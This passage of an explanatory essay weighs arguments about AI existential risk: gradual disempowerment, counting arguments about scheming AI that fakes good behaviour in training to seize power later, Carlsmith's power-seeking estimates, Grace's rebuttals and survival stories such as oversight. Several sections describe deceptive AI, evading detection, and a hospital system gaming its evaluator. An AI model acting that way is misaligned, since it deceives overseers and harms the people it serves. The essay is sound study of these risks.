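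All this could happen without a visible breakdown. Output might rise sharply, crime might fall and elections might take place on schedule. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before it is complete. People who relied on wages as a warning would then see good news until quite late.

The evidence that people benefit when states depend on them is better than the evidence that losing this dependence would be disastrous. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy with generous public services, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a state needs taxes less. Many states also pay pensions to people who no longer work. However, Norway still needs workers, soldiers and officials, and pensioners can vote and often have adult children with jobs. No state has yet been able to do without nearly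 all of its people, so history provides no direct test.

The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stopped while people were still better at some essential jobs, institutions would need at least those people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which machines are more competitive than people in almost every role.

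### Adapting, correcting and keeping control

People have long used technology to live in places that would otherwise kill them. According to *Who Pays the Heat Debt?*, parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf have already come close to a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C and in some places briefly passed it. People still live in these regions. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* warns that a single heat threshold can therefore overstate the danger, although it can also understate it.

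Air conditioning provides redundancy, a second way to meet the same need. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a deadly heatwave in a given year and a 1% chance that the cooling fails. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.1%. But during a heatwave many people turn on their air conditioning at once, which strains the power grid, so the real chance could be higher.

Critch and Krueger reply that people can visit the ocean floor or space only while machines keep conditions safe for them. Technology widens the range of places where people can live, but it also adds new conditions that they depend on. A family in a cooled flat can survive a heatwave as long as it has electricity, spare parts and someone willing to supply them. The family could lose this protection if an economy that no longer needed people controlled the electricity.

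A better reason for hope is that people often notice damage and correct it. Critch and Krueger give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals. Governments signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs were harming the ozone layer. But new technology can act faster than people can respond. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing trading algorithms helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices.

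Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing a gradual loss of power would be enough to stop it, because a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies could also use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Tobacco companies did this for decades, but many governments eventually restricted smoking, so such campaigns can fail. Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to measure the loss of influence, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, which could alert people while they still had enough power to act.

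People can correct mistakes only if they keep control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 podcast interview, Critch compares the conditions on Earth to knobs. People do not set them perfectly, but they can turn one back if it starts to go wrong. He thinks humanity could still stop climate change if everyone agreed to. With a prepotent system, people could not turn the knobs back, and its makers would have to steer it through what he calls a "keyhole" of survivable futures. He concludes that nobody should build one, even to protect humanity, but admits that he may be confused and that making such a system safe may turn out to be easy.

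Critch and Krueger define prepotent AI as unstoppable, so their argument concerns what would happen if such a system existed and doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one. They do explain how people might create one by accident. One group might run a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another might publish an algorithm that provides it. Neither group would have meant to create a prepotent system, so neither would have taken the necessary precautions. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes another way that people could lose control, in which they become unable to stop a whole economy as strikes, taxes and protests lose their effect.

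Even an unstoppable system might keep people alive if its makers had taken enough care. Critch and Krueger cite two conflicting lines of research. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex systems with tightly linked parts will eventually fail badly, but studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that people can run hazardous systems for decades without an accident. A few safe decades would not be enough, though, for a system that nobody could ever switch off, because it would have to keep the Earth habitable for as long as people hoped to live there.

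## The case that counting possibilities does not give probabilities

Someone could agree with Critch and Krueger that most ways of transforming the Earth would make it unlivable, and with Yudkowsky and Soares that most goals an AI could have are bad for people, and still deny that a catastrophe is likely. For example, most codes don't open a combination lock, but we can't infer from that how often its owner gets in.

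A counting argument uses an outcome's share of the possibilities to estimate its probability. The premises are that one kind of outcome greatly outnumbers another and that nobody has a strong reason to expect the rarer kind. The conclusion is that the more common kind is much more likely. For example, someone might argue that an AI will probably cause disaster because most possible goals would lead it to do so and nobody knows which goal it will have.

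### The principle of indifference

Turning a share of possibilities into a probability requires a rule. The usual one is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. If exactly one of k possibilities is true, each then has a probability of 1/k. For example, if one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and the police have no clues, each resident has a one in 1,000 chance of being guilty. According to *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018), Jakob Bernoulli introduced the principle, and John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921.

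Careless use of the rule produces nonsense. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives the example of a book whose colour nobody knows. The book is either red or not red, so the probability that it is red seems to be 1/2. But the same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, and the three probabilities add up to more than one. Yudkowsky warns against the same mistake in his remark about the lottery.

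Listing individual colours instead of "red" and "not red" doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as one colour. A paint shop might stock fifty reds and three blacks. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the general difficulty that the probabilities can change when someone regroups the possibilities or measures them on a different scale.

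Some people who see the weaknesses of the rule still want to keep it. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, discuss a person who knows that the world contains several people in situations exactly like his own, and can't tell which of them he is. They think it is very reasonable for him to give each possibility the same probability if he has no reason to do otherwise. But they argue that the philosopher Adam Elga's derivation of this rule fails because he assumes what he wanted to prove.

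### Bertrand's paradox

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that careful people can answer in different ways. A circle with a radius of 1 contains an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. If a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

One method is to choose both ends of the chord at random. We can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, so the probability is 1/3.

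Someone else might choose a radius, pick a point along it at random, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Chords get shorter as they get further from the centre, and a chord as long as a side crosses the radius at its midpoint. Half the points on the radius are closer to the centre than that, so the probability is 1/2.

It would be just as natural to pick a point at random inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the centre. Those points form a circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

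Each method chooses a different feature of the chord uniformly, either its ends, its distance from the centre or its midpoint. The question gives no reason to prefer one method, because "at random" doesn't specify how to draw a chord. Building a machine to draw chords would settle the answer by fixing the method.

A "random AI goal" is at least as unclear as a random chord. It could mean a random sentence that describes a goal. It could mean the goal of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters, if those values were set at random. Or it could mean whatever goal results when a company trains such a network on human writing and judgements. The share of goals that suit people could be very different in each case, and companies don't choose an AI's goal by picking sentences or parameters at random.

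The problem remains even though a real computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, which someone could in principle count. *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out that Bertrand's paradox matters even for problems that seem to have a finite list of outcomes, because those may be the wrong outcomes to treat as equally likely.

### An argument about AI that deceives its trainers

The main dispute over counting in AI is about what *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls schemers. A schemer is an AI system that understands how its developers are training it and tries to perform well so that it, or other AI systems, can gain power later.

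He explains the counting argument with a system whose developers reward it for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer will earn a high reward only if it wants gold coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, and it would have the same reason to collect coins for now. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer would therefore do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

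This is a better argument than one that treats an AI as a random pick from all possible minds. On this argument, training eliminates nearly every goal, but most of the goals that remain belong to schemers. But it relies on the assumption that performing well in training is a good way to gain power later, and Carlsmith isn't sure of that. For example, training might keep changing the system's goals anyway, so a schemer's efforts could end up serving a goal it didn't have when it made them.

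Carlsmith also doubts the last step. If someone lives near ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he ate. Similarly, training might be more likely to produce one kind of system even if there are many more possible systems of another kind. Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a system to become a schemer and still do well, so without a strong reason to think that training would avoid them all, we should take the possibility seriously.

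He admits that this is informal and unprincipled. His gut estimate is that the chance of scheming is about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and was trained with methods like those of 2023.

Neither version of the argument covers every way AI could go wrong. Even if nobody had reason to expect scheming, a system that never deceived its trainers could still have dangerous aims, somebody could deliberately build an AI to seize power, and competition could push people out of the economy in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

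### Why neural networks don't just memorise

Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They give a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. A network that has learned a real pattern must give particular answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers. There are therefore more possible networks that memorise than that learn, so by this argument we should expect training to produce one that memorises, a failure called overfitting.

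Their example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to match every pair with a sum is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The researchers trained the network on 992 addition problems. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 of the possible ways of answering get all 992 right. One picked at random from these would, on average, get about one in 19,999 new problems right. The share that would get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate, yet real networks do learn to add.

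Networks can represent bad solutions as well as good ones. When Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set, the resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Belrose and Pope report that bad solutions usually lie quite close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training passed by many networks that scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%, and arrived at one that scored 98.5%. Larger networks can represent even more bad solutions, but they usually do better on new examples than smaller ones.

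Belrose and Pope conclude that counting is a bad way to predict what training will produce because it relies on the principle of indifference. Coins and dice appear to support the principle only because manufacturers design them to land evenly. A die could in theory come to rest in any orientation, but it almost never stops on a corner.

Belrose and Pope also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's more cautious version of the principle, which applies only to whatever is most basic in explaining the rest. On this version, counting goals could make sense if an AI had a separate component that held its goal and directed everything else it did. They doubt that training produces such a component, because a network that could pursue any goal would waste capacity it could use for its actual job. They think a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and that its "goal" is a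 convenient summary of them.

Even a component that looked like a goal might not work like one. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a second program picks the plan that seems least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough plans, they expect the system to find ones that fool the second program, such as a plan to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to hack a server or blackmail the managers. They may be right that the system wouldn't scheme, but it would still fail badly if it left patients untreated.

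Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parallel argument can't support such a low figure, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming. They mention some direct evidence, but only briefly. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle clues that it could escape.

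### Counting programs instead of answers

One reply is that the addition example counts the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many different settings can give exactly the same answers. A simple rule leaves more parameters free to take any value, so more settings produce it. Counting settings could therefore favour learning the rule over memorising the answers.

In a made-up example, someone picks at random from all the 20,000-bit computer programs that solve the 992 addition problems. A program that memorises has to store 992 answers, which takes about 14,000 bits, leaving about 6,000 that can be anything. If a general rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, a program that uses it has 19,000 bits free. There are then about 2^19,000 programs that add and only about 2^6,000 that memorise. Almost all of these programs therefore get new problems right, even though almost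 every way of matching pairs with sums gets new problems wrong. As with Bertrand's chords, the answer depends on what one treats as equally likely.

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that the corrected count still supports the worry about AI. "Pursue whatever goal happens to be stored here" is a shorter instruction than one that spells out what being helpful means. Whatever happened to be in that part of the memory would become the goal, and a capable system with almost any such goal would have a reason to behave well in training. Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra computing, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but he thinks this may matter very little in a powerful system.

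Another commenter asks what counting the possibilities adds once each one is weighted by its simplicity. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws. Almost all possible guesses about its chance of landing heads are wrong, but someone who has watched the throws can be very confident that the chance is close to 60%.

To apply the corrected count to scheming, researchers would have to estimate what share of the parameter settings that do well in training produce schemers. They would have to do this for networks that don't exist yet, and they don't understand even today's networks well enough to make such an estimate.

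### Does the success of training refute the worry?

People who defend the hazy argument also say that it was reasonable to worry about overfitting before the evidence came in, even though the worry turned out to be wrong. Belrose and Pope themselves cite a popular textbook from 2006, which explains that infinitely many complicated curves pass through any set of data points and almost all of them are terrible at predicting new points.

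Bob can illustrate this too. Suppose his town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and a single Indian one, and all we know is that he ate out on Saturday. A Chinese restaurant is a good guess. We then learn that the town has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and that Bob went golfing last week. Counting would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but this gives us little reason to change our guess about his dinner.

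The fact that networks learn patterns would be good evidence against scheming if whatever causes this also made hidden plans less likely. A preference for simple solutions is an obvious candidate, but nobody has shown that it makes scheming less likely. A schemer could have a simple goal and pursue it consistently during training and afterwards.

People had to learn how to train networks. If early researchers ran into overfitting and then found ways to prevent it, the success of today's networks doesn't show that an unsolved problem will be easy to solve.

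Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the same kind of history. They say that OpenAI's language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, a period in which the company released successive models and patched the problems it noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one try with a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will first pass through many intermediate levels of power, at which people can find and correct mistakes. They compare these intermediate systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world.

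This method works best on faults that people can see. If a network has only memorised its examples, people can find out by asking it new questions. A schemer would try to pass whatever test its developers set, so a series of passes would be less reassuring.

### Proteins, legs and the space of possible minds

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the case for doom with a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists estimate what share of possible proteins would work, sometimes putting it at one in 10^77 or one in 10^150, and conclude that nature could not have found one by chance. This ignores natural selection. Mutations are random, but organisms with harmful ones tend to leave fewer descendants, so useful changes build up over many generations. Working proteins also resemble each other. The proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% similar, so altering one is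 a much easier way to get the other than starting from nothing.

Gyges thinks that AI development has the same two advantages. Developers train their systems on human writing and choose targets that reflect human concerns, so they aren't drawing minds at random. They also start from existing systems that they can study. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 about all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, but nearly all of those minds have no realistic chance of ever existing.

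The comparison is fair to some of Yudkowsky's writing. Gyges quotes a 2013 piece in which Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence with randomly generated preferences would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. It is less fair to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a separate premise that developers have little control over a system's goals. Gyges sees this premise as another form of the counting argument, but developers with so little control would have a problem even if the goals weren't drawn at random. Gyges doesn't claim that AI is safe, and accepts that careless people could cause a disaster.

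A defender of counting can also drop the claim that goals are drawn at random and still insist that friendly goals are rare. Bertrand's three answers differ, but only between 1/4 and 1/2. If almost every natural way of measuring the possible goals makes friendly ones extremely rare, not knowing which to use gives little reason to expect a friendly goal. For example, suppose someone set all the parameters of an enormous network at random. A tiny fraction of the settings might produce a superintelligence, and hardly any of those superintelligences would care about people. Friendly systems would become common only if someone built very specific information about people into the method for choosing the settings.

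Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most might produce shapeless lumps of brain. But legs are common among the intelligent animals that actually evolved. Nobody had to specify them by hand, because animals that could get around on land left more descendants. Similarly, human writing and judgements could supply the specific information about people that a friendly AI needs.

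This answer shows that a rare feature can be the normal result of selection, but not that friendliness will be. Legs spread because they were useful to the animals that had them. Care for people would spread among AI systems if it helped them score well in training, but pretending to care might help just as much.

### Cookies and hidden motives

Barnett and colleagues make a related point with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous, or she might be trying to poison everyone. One could say that most possible goals that involve sharing cookies are not generous, but without specific evidence against her, that would be a silly reason to refuse a cookie. They think Yudkowsky and Soares reason the same way when they say that most goals that could make an AI act friendly would have terrible results if the AI pursued them hard.

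People trust their colleagues because they know a lot about human beings, including how rarely people poison each other, so the number of motives a colleague could have is irrelevant. Nobody knows AI systems nearly as well, although Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use them every day in situations that never came up in training. They wrote in November 2025 that people had rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence because developers had repeatedly trained the systems until they acted friendly.

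Barnett and colleagues call this way of arguing unfalsifiable, because bad behaviour counts for the theory but good behaviour never counts against it. That complaint is fair against anyone who won't say in advance what would change their mind. But the theory may still be testable. If an accountant who might be stealing keeps perfect books, the firm's owner doesn't have to either trust the books or assume the worst, because she can look for something that an honest accountant and a thief would do differently.

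### How much selection would be enough?

Counting still has a use, because it shows how much selection a good result would take. Carlsmith gives an invented example in which there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If training picked among them at random, a schemer would be all but certain. But suppose that each of n training steps rules out half of the remaining schemers and none of the other systems. The odds in favour of a schemer are then

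2^100 × (1/2)^n = 2^(100−n) to 1

After 100 steps the odds are even, and after 110 they are about 1,000 to 1 against a schemer. A large training run may involve more than a million steps, so even if schemers vastly outnumber the other possible models, training may still not produce one.

The calculation assumes that training steps distinguish schemers from other systems. If both kinds always earned the same reward, a million steps would rule out the same share of each, and the odds would still be 2^100 to 1. Counting possibilities shows how many times the odds must be halved, but only facts about training can show whether that happens.

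Barnett and colleagues think that training gives developers a lot of control. Natural selection can shape behaviour only through genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts all of a network's parameters directly. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everybody condemns lending money at interest. The child will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

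Carlsmith gives more specific reasons why schemers might do worse in training. Before a system understands that it is in training, any goal that leads it to give up reward now for something later will lower its score. Once it understands this, a schemer has to work out how each task serves its long-term plan and watch for chances to escape. Another system could spend that effort on the task, and developers could increase the schemer's disadvantage by giving systems less time to think. But he warns that the disadvantage might be too small to matter among everything else that affects training, and that a system that became a schemer early enough might stay one.

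## The case that catastrophe also needs many things to happen

Many things would still have to happen before an AI system with dangerous aims could destroy humanity. Its developers would have to release it or let it escape, it would have to gain enough power to overcome human resistance, and it would have to keep that power while people tried to take it back. People would survive if any one of these steps failed. On this description, the situation is the reverse of the one in the Human Fragility Argument, where survival requires many things to go right and any one failure leads to catastrophe.

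A burglar has the same problem. He has to get over the fence, past the dog and through the lock, then leave before the police arrive, and any one of these defences can stop him. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, he succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts. The fragility of the vases in the house affects how much damage he could do with a hammer, but not how likely he is to reach them.

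### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that such a chain of events would occur by 2070 and cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that can plan and understand what they could do with power over people. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

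| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that every premise so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
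| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The premises don't have to be independent for this to work, because each probability already takes the earlier premises into account.

Carlsmith put only a 40% probability on the premise that safe systems are much harder to build. He reasoned that a system has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one, and that developers can limit its abilities and watch what it does. They can also select strongly against any power-seeking they see in training. A system that pretended to be safe might get through, but he saw this as a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking for.

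He also thought that people would probably react to early disasters. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause, far short of the defeat of humanity. Harm on that scale could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States.

The 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, scientists might build such systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure also leaves out harm from people who deliberately misuse AI.

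Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, chose his own probabilities for the same premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, and later thought it should be more like 4%. His agreement with Carlsmith is weaker evidence than it looks, because modest changes to the probabilities change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to Carlsmith's probability for each of the first five premises raises his estimate to 12%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high probabilities, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

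### Why he raised the estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His old figures gave a 65% chance that people would build these systems and a 5% chance of catastrophe, which implied that once the systems existed, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He expected to be much more frightened than that when faced with machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion.

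Someone's estimate of a risk today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a man is 80% sure that a coming AI model will be alarmingly capable, and knows that he would then put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. To be consistent, he should put it at 40% or more now, because 80% of 50% is 40%, so an estimate of 10% is too low.

This works only if his later fear would be a good guide to the actual risk. People with a phobia of flying know they will be terrified on the plane, but they shouldn't conclude that the plane is likely to crash. Carlsmith accepts that this is a judgement call, and trusts his future self because that self will have seen more evidence. His revision came from a prediction about his own reactions, so other people could reasonably give it less weight.

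A simpler reason to expect the estimate to rise is that Carlsmith's figures include a 48% chance that by 2070 people either couldn't build these systems or had no strong incentive to. Someone who is now sure of both the ability and the incentive, and accepts his other four figures, should put the risk at about 10%.

### Grace's counterarguments

Bad aims lead to a catastrophe only if an AI pursues them relentlessly, and Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that it would. A system that always did whatever best served a single goal would have some reason to control everything. But a system can work towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it, as a thermostat does. Grace thinks a machine could tidy a house through a vast collection of learned reactions and never look for new ways to make the world tidier. Customers who can't state their wishes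 exactly would have a reason to prefer such a machine. Companies have since built many AI agents that pursue tasks over several steps, so there is clearly substantial demand for AI that pursues goals. But an agent can complete its tasks without wanting to control everything.

She also questions how bad an AI's aims would be. People's values differ, so an AI whose values were slightly off might be no worse than a stranger. Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom seems to her like a mistake someone would make when writing down human values from memory. A child who draws a face from memory might leave out the nose, but AI systems trained on photographs almost never do. The comparison is reassuring only if training on values works as well as training on faces. Anyone can see a missing nose, but a system could pretend to have the right values, and Grace accepts that its real values could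 then be almost anything.

Her most distinctive point is that human power doesn't come mainly from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than any human might therefore contribute a lot to science but still be unable to outdo a whole society. It might also have no money, legal rights or allies, and its owners would keep what it earned.

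This counts more against a sudden takeover by a few systems than against a gradual takeover by many. Grace suspects that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at working together, and she accepts that they might take power in the long run.

An AI would also have to find taking over the world worth the effort. Grace would like a good romance, and controlling the universe might help her find one, but it would take so much effort that the idea is ridiculous. Similarly, an AI that wanted to increase Amazon's market share might find better methods than killing everyone. Taking over would require less effort for an AI that could defeat humanity easily, but Grace says nobody has shown how much less it would require.

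Finally, Grace repeats the argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual. They cause serious problems, but people have kept those problems under control. One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders or report a crime. Grace answers that if this is what keeps us safe, the argument about AI should include it as a premise. That is fair, and Kulveit and colleagues partly supply what she asks for by describing what happens when institutions stop needing people. Grace concludes that the danger from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

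### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of estimates like Carlsmith's say that dividing an event into many stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The multiplication is correct, but people tend to underestimate the probabilities of later stages because they don't fully imagine what they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened.

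Suppose someone estimates a runner's chance of finishing a marathon by giving her a 95% chance of getting through each of the 26 miles. The answer is

0.95^26 ≈ 0.26

or 26%, although nearly everyone who starts a big city marathon finishes it. A woman who has run 20 miles has shown that she is fit and has trained, so her chance of completing the next mile is much better than 95%. For 97% of runners to finish, the average chance for each mile has to be about 99.9%.

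Few people are comfortable giving a figure like 99.9%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that moderate probabilities sound reasonable, so a long list of them can be persuasive even when multiplying them gives a figure that is far too small. In some psychology experiments, splitting an event into parts also changed how likely people thought it was.

Carlsmith knew of this problem and tried to reduce it. He rewrote his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as an argument that humanity would avoid this kind of catastrophe, and got about 95%. He admits that this was a weak test, because he was used to thinking in terms of his six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. But he also warns that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen.

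The same mistake can make a catastrophe look too likely. If someone lists 20 ways for AI to destroy humanity, gives each a 5% chance and treats them as independent, the calculated chance that at least one happens is about 64%. But some of the 20 may be the same disaster under different names, and even 5% may be far too high for the others.

### Soares on disjunctive ruin

So8res believes that survival is a narrow target. He wrote his list of things that must go right because some readers thought he saw catastrophe as the narrow target and was predicting that humanity would hit it. He thinks dividing a catastrophe into stages is the wrong way to start, because it assumes that humanity is safe if any stage fails to happen.

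*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly objects that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem may lead people to underestimate the risk, because it focuses on how humanity could avoid a catastrophe rather than on how to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. If none of Carlsmith's scenarios has come true by 2070, people may still face the same danger in 2071.

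But a commenter called titotal objected that Soares seemed almost certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise. Soares's list depends on this claim, because if people could usually beat such a system, they could fail at many items on the list and still survive.

Bensinger replied that human intelligence is far below what is possible. Most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the skill people had developed over 2,500 years at the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He takes this as a strong hint, though not proof, that AI could also outdo people in science. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he adds that this could happen in any of several ways, because an AI would need only one large advantage, such as speed or mathematical ability.

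The example of Go supports him less than it seems to. A program can play millions of games under rules that never change, but an AI that wanted to defeat humanity would have to act in a world it couldn't fully simulate, against people who could change their methods. Grace's examples also suggest that a single mental advantage is often not enough. But a very large advantage in speed would be unlike any difference between two people, so we can't settle the question from human history.

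Soares also accepts that some items on his list can make up for others. For instance, a good enough technical solution might make cooperation between companies unnecessary. So his list includes alternative ways to survive as well as conditions that must all hold, and anyone calculating a probability from it would first have to separate the two.

### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They count humanity as surviving only if people avoid extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of any meaningful control over their own lives. They describe four ways humanity could survive and raise an objection to each.

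In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. The objection is that AI has improved quickly and attracts a lot of money and talent. AI also might not need to be superintelligent to pose a threat, since millions of systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would lead to such systems. The ban would have to last for thousands of years, even though each country and company would gain from breaking it. Governments would also have to decide what to forbid. A ban on only the most advanced systems would be hard to define precisely, and a ban on all machine learning would be far more drastic.

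In the alignment story, people build extremely powerful systems whose goals keep them from destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues object that AI systems and people would compete for scarce resources, and that people's attempts to control AI would give it another reason for conflict. In the oversight story, some systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. More powerful systems would need more reliable safeguards, but there are limits to how reliable safeguards can be.

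Humanity needs only one of these stories to come true. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, a common picture in the study of accidents. Each slice has holes, and a disaster gets through only if holes in all of them line up. If each story has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is

0.5^4 ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is

0.9^4 ≈ 0.66

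or about 66%. These calculations require the chance that each story fails when the earlier ones have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues explain this with a person stranded on an island, whom either of two companies might send a boat to rescue. To find her chance of rescue, we need to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. If a storm has kept one boat in port, it has probably kept the other there too.

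Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories. To get the total below 1%, each story would need a chance of at least about 68% of succeeding after the others had failed. That is a lot to expect of a ban that must last thousands of years, but perhaps not as much to expect of alignment. They say the objections to the four stories are structurally independent, but the failures might not be. A race between countries could make a ban impossible, leave too little time for alignment research and lead companies to weaken their oversight.

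### From a disaster to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards extinction is not evidence for the whole path. An AI would first have to cause harm in the real world, and that harm would have to spread widely. People would then have to fail to stop it before it became a catastrophe for civilisation, and afterwards fail to preserve or rebuild what they needed. Even a financial collapse or a regional war on an unprecedented scale would leave many people alive, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt.

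Some permanent losses require fewer of these steps. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but can never regain control of their future. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, as in the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Carlsmith's 5% covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

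How much the extra steps protect people depends on what causes the disaster. Living far apart helps people survive a war or an epidemic that misses some places or eventually ends. It would help much less against Critch and Krueger's prepotent AI, which could keep changing the whole planet after the first cities had fallen. One cause could then bring about several of the steps that Sienicki and Sienicki list. They assign no probability to extinction, and warn that blocking one path may leave others open.

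### One event tree, described in two ways

An event tree shows what might happen at each stage and how likely each branch is. Suppose a new AI system has a 40% chance of having dangerous aims. If it does, there is a 50% chance that its developers miss them in testing and release it. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that people can't stop it. The tree has four possible endings.

| Ending | Probability |
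|---|---|
| The system's aims are safe | 60% |
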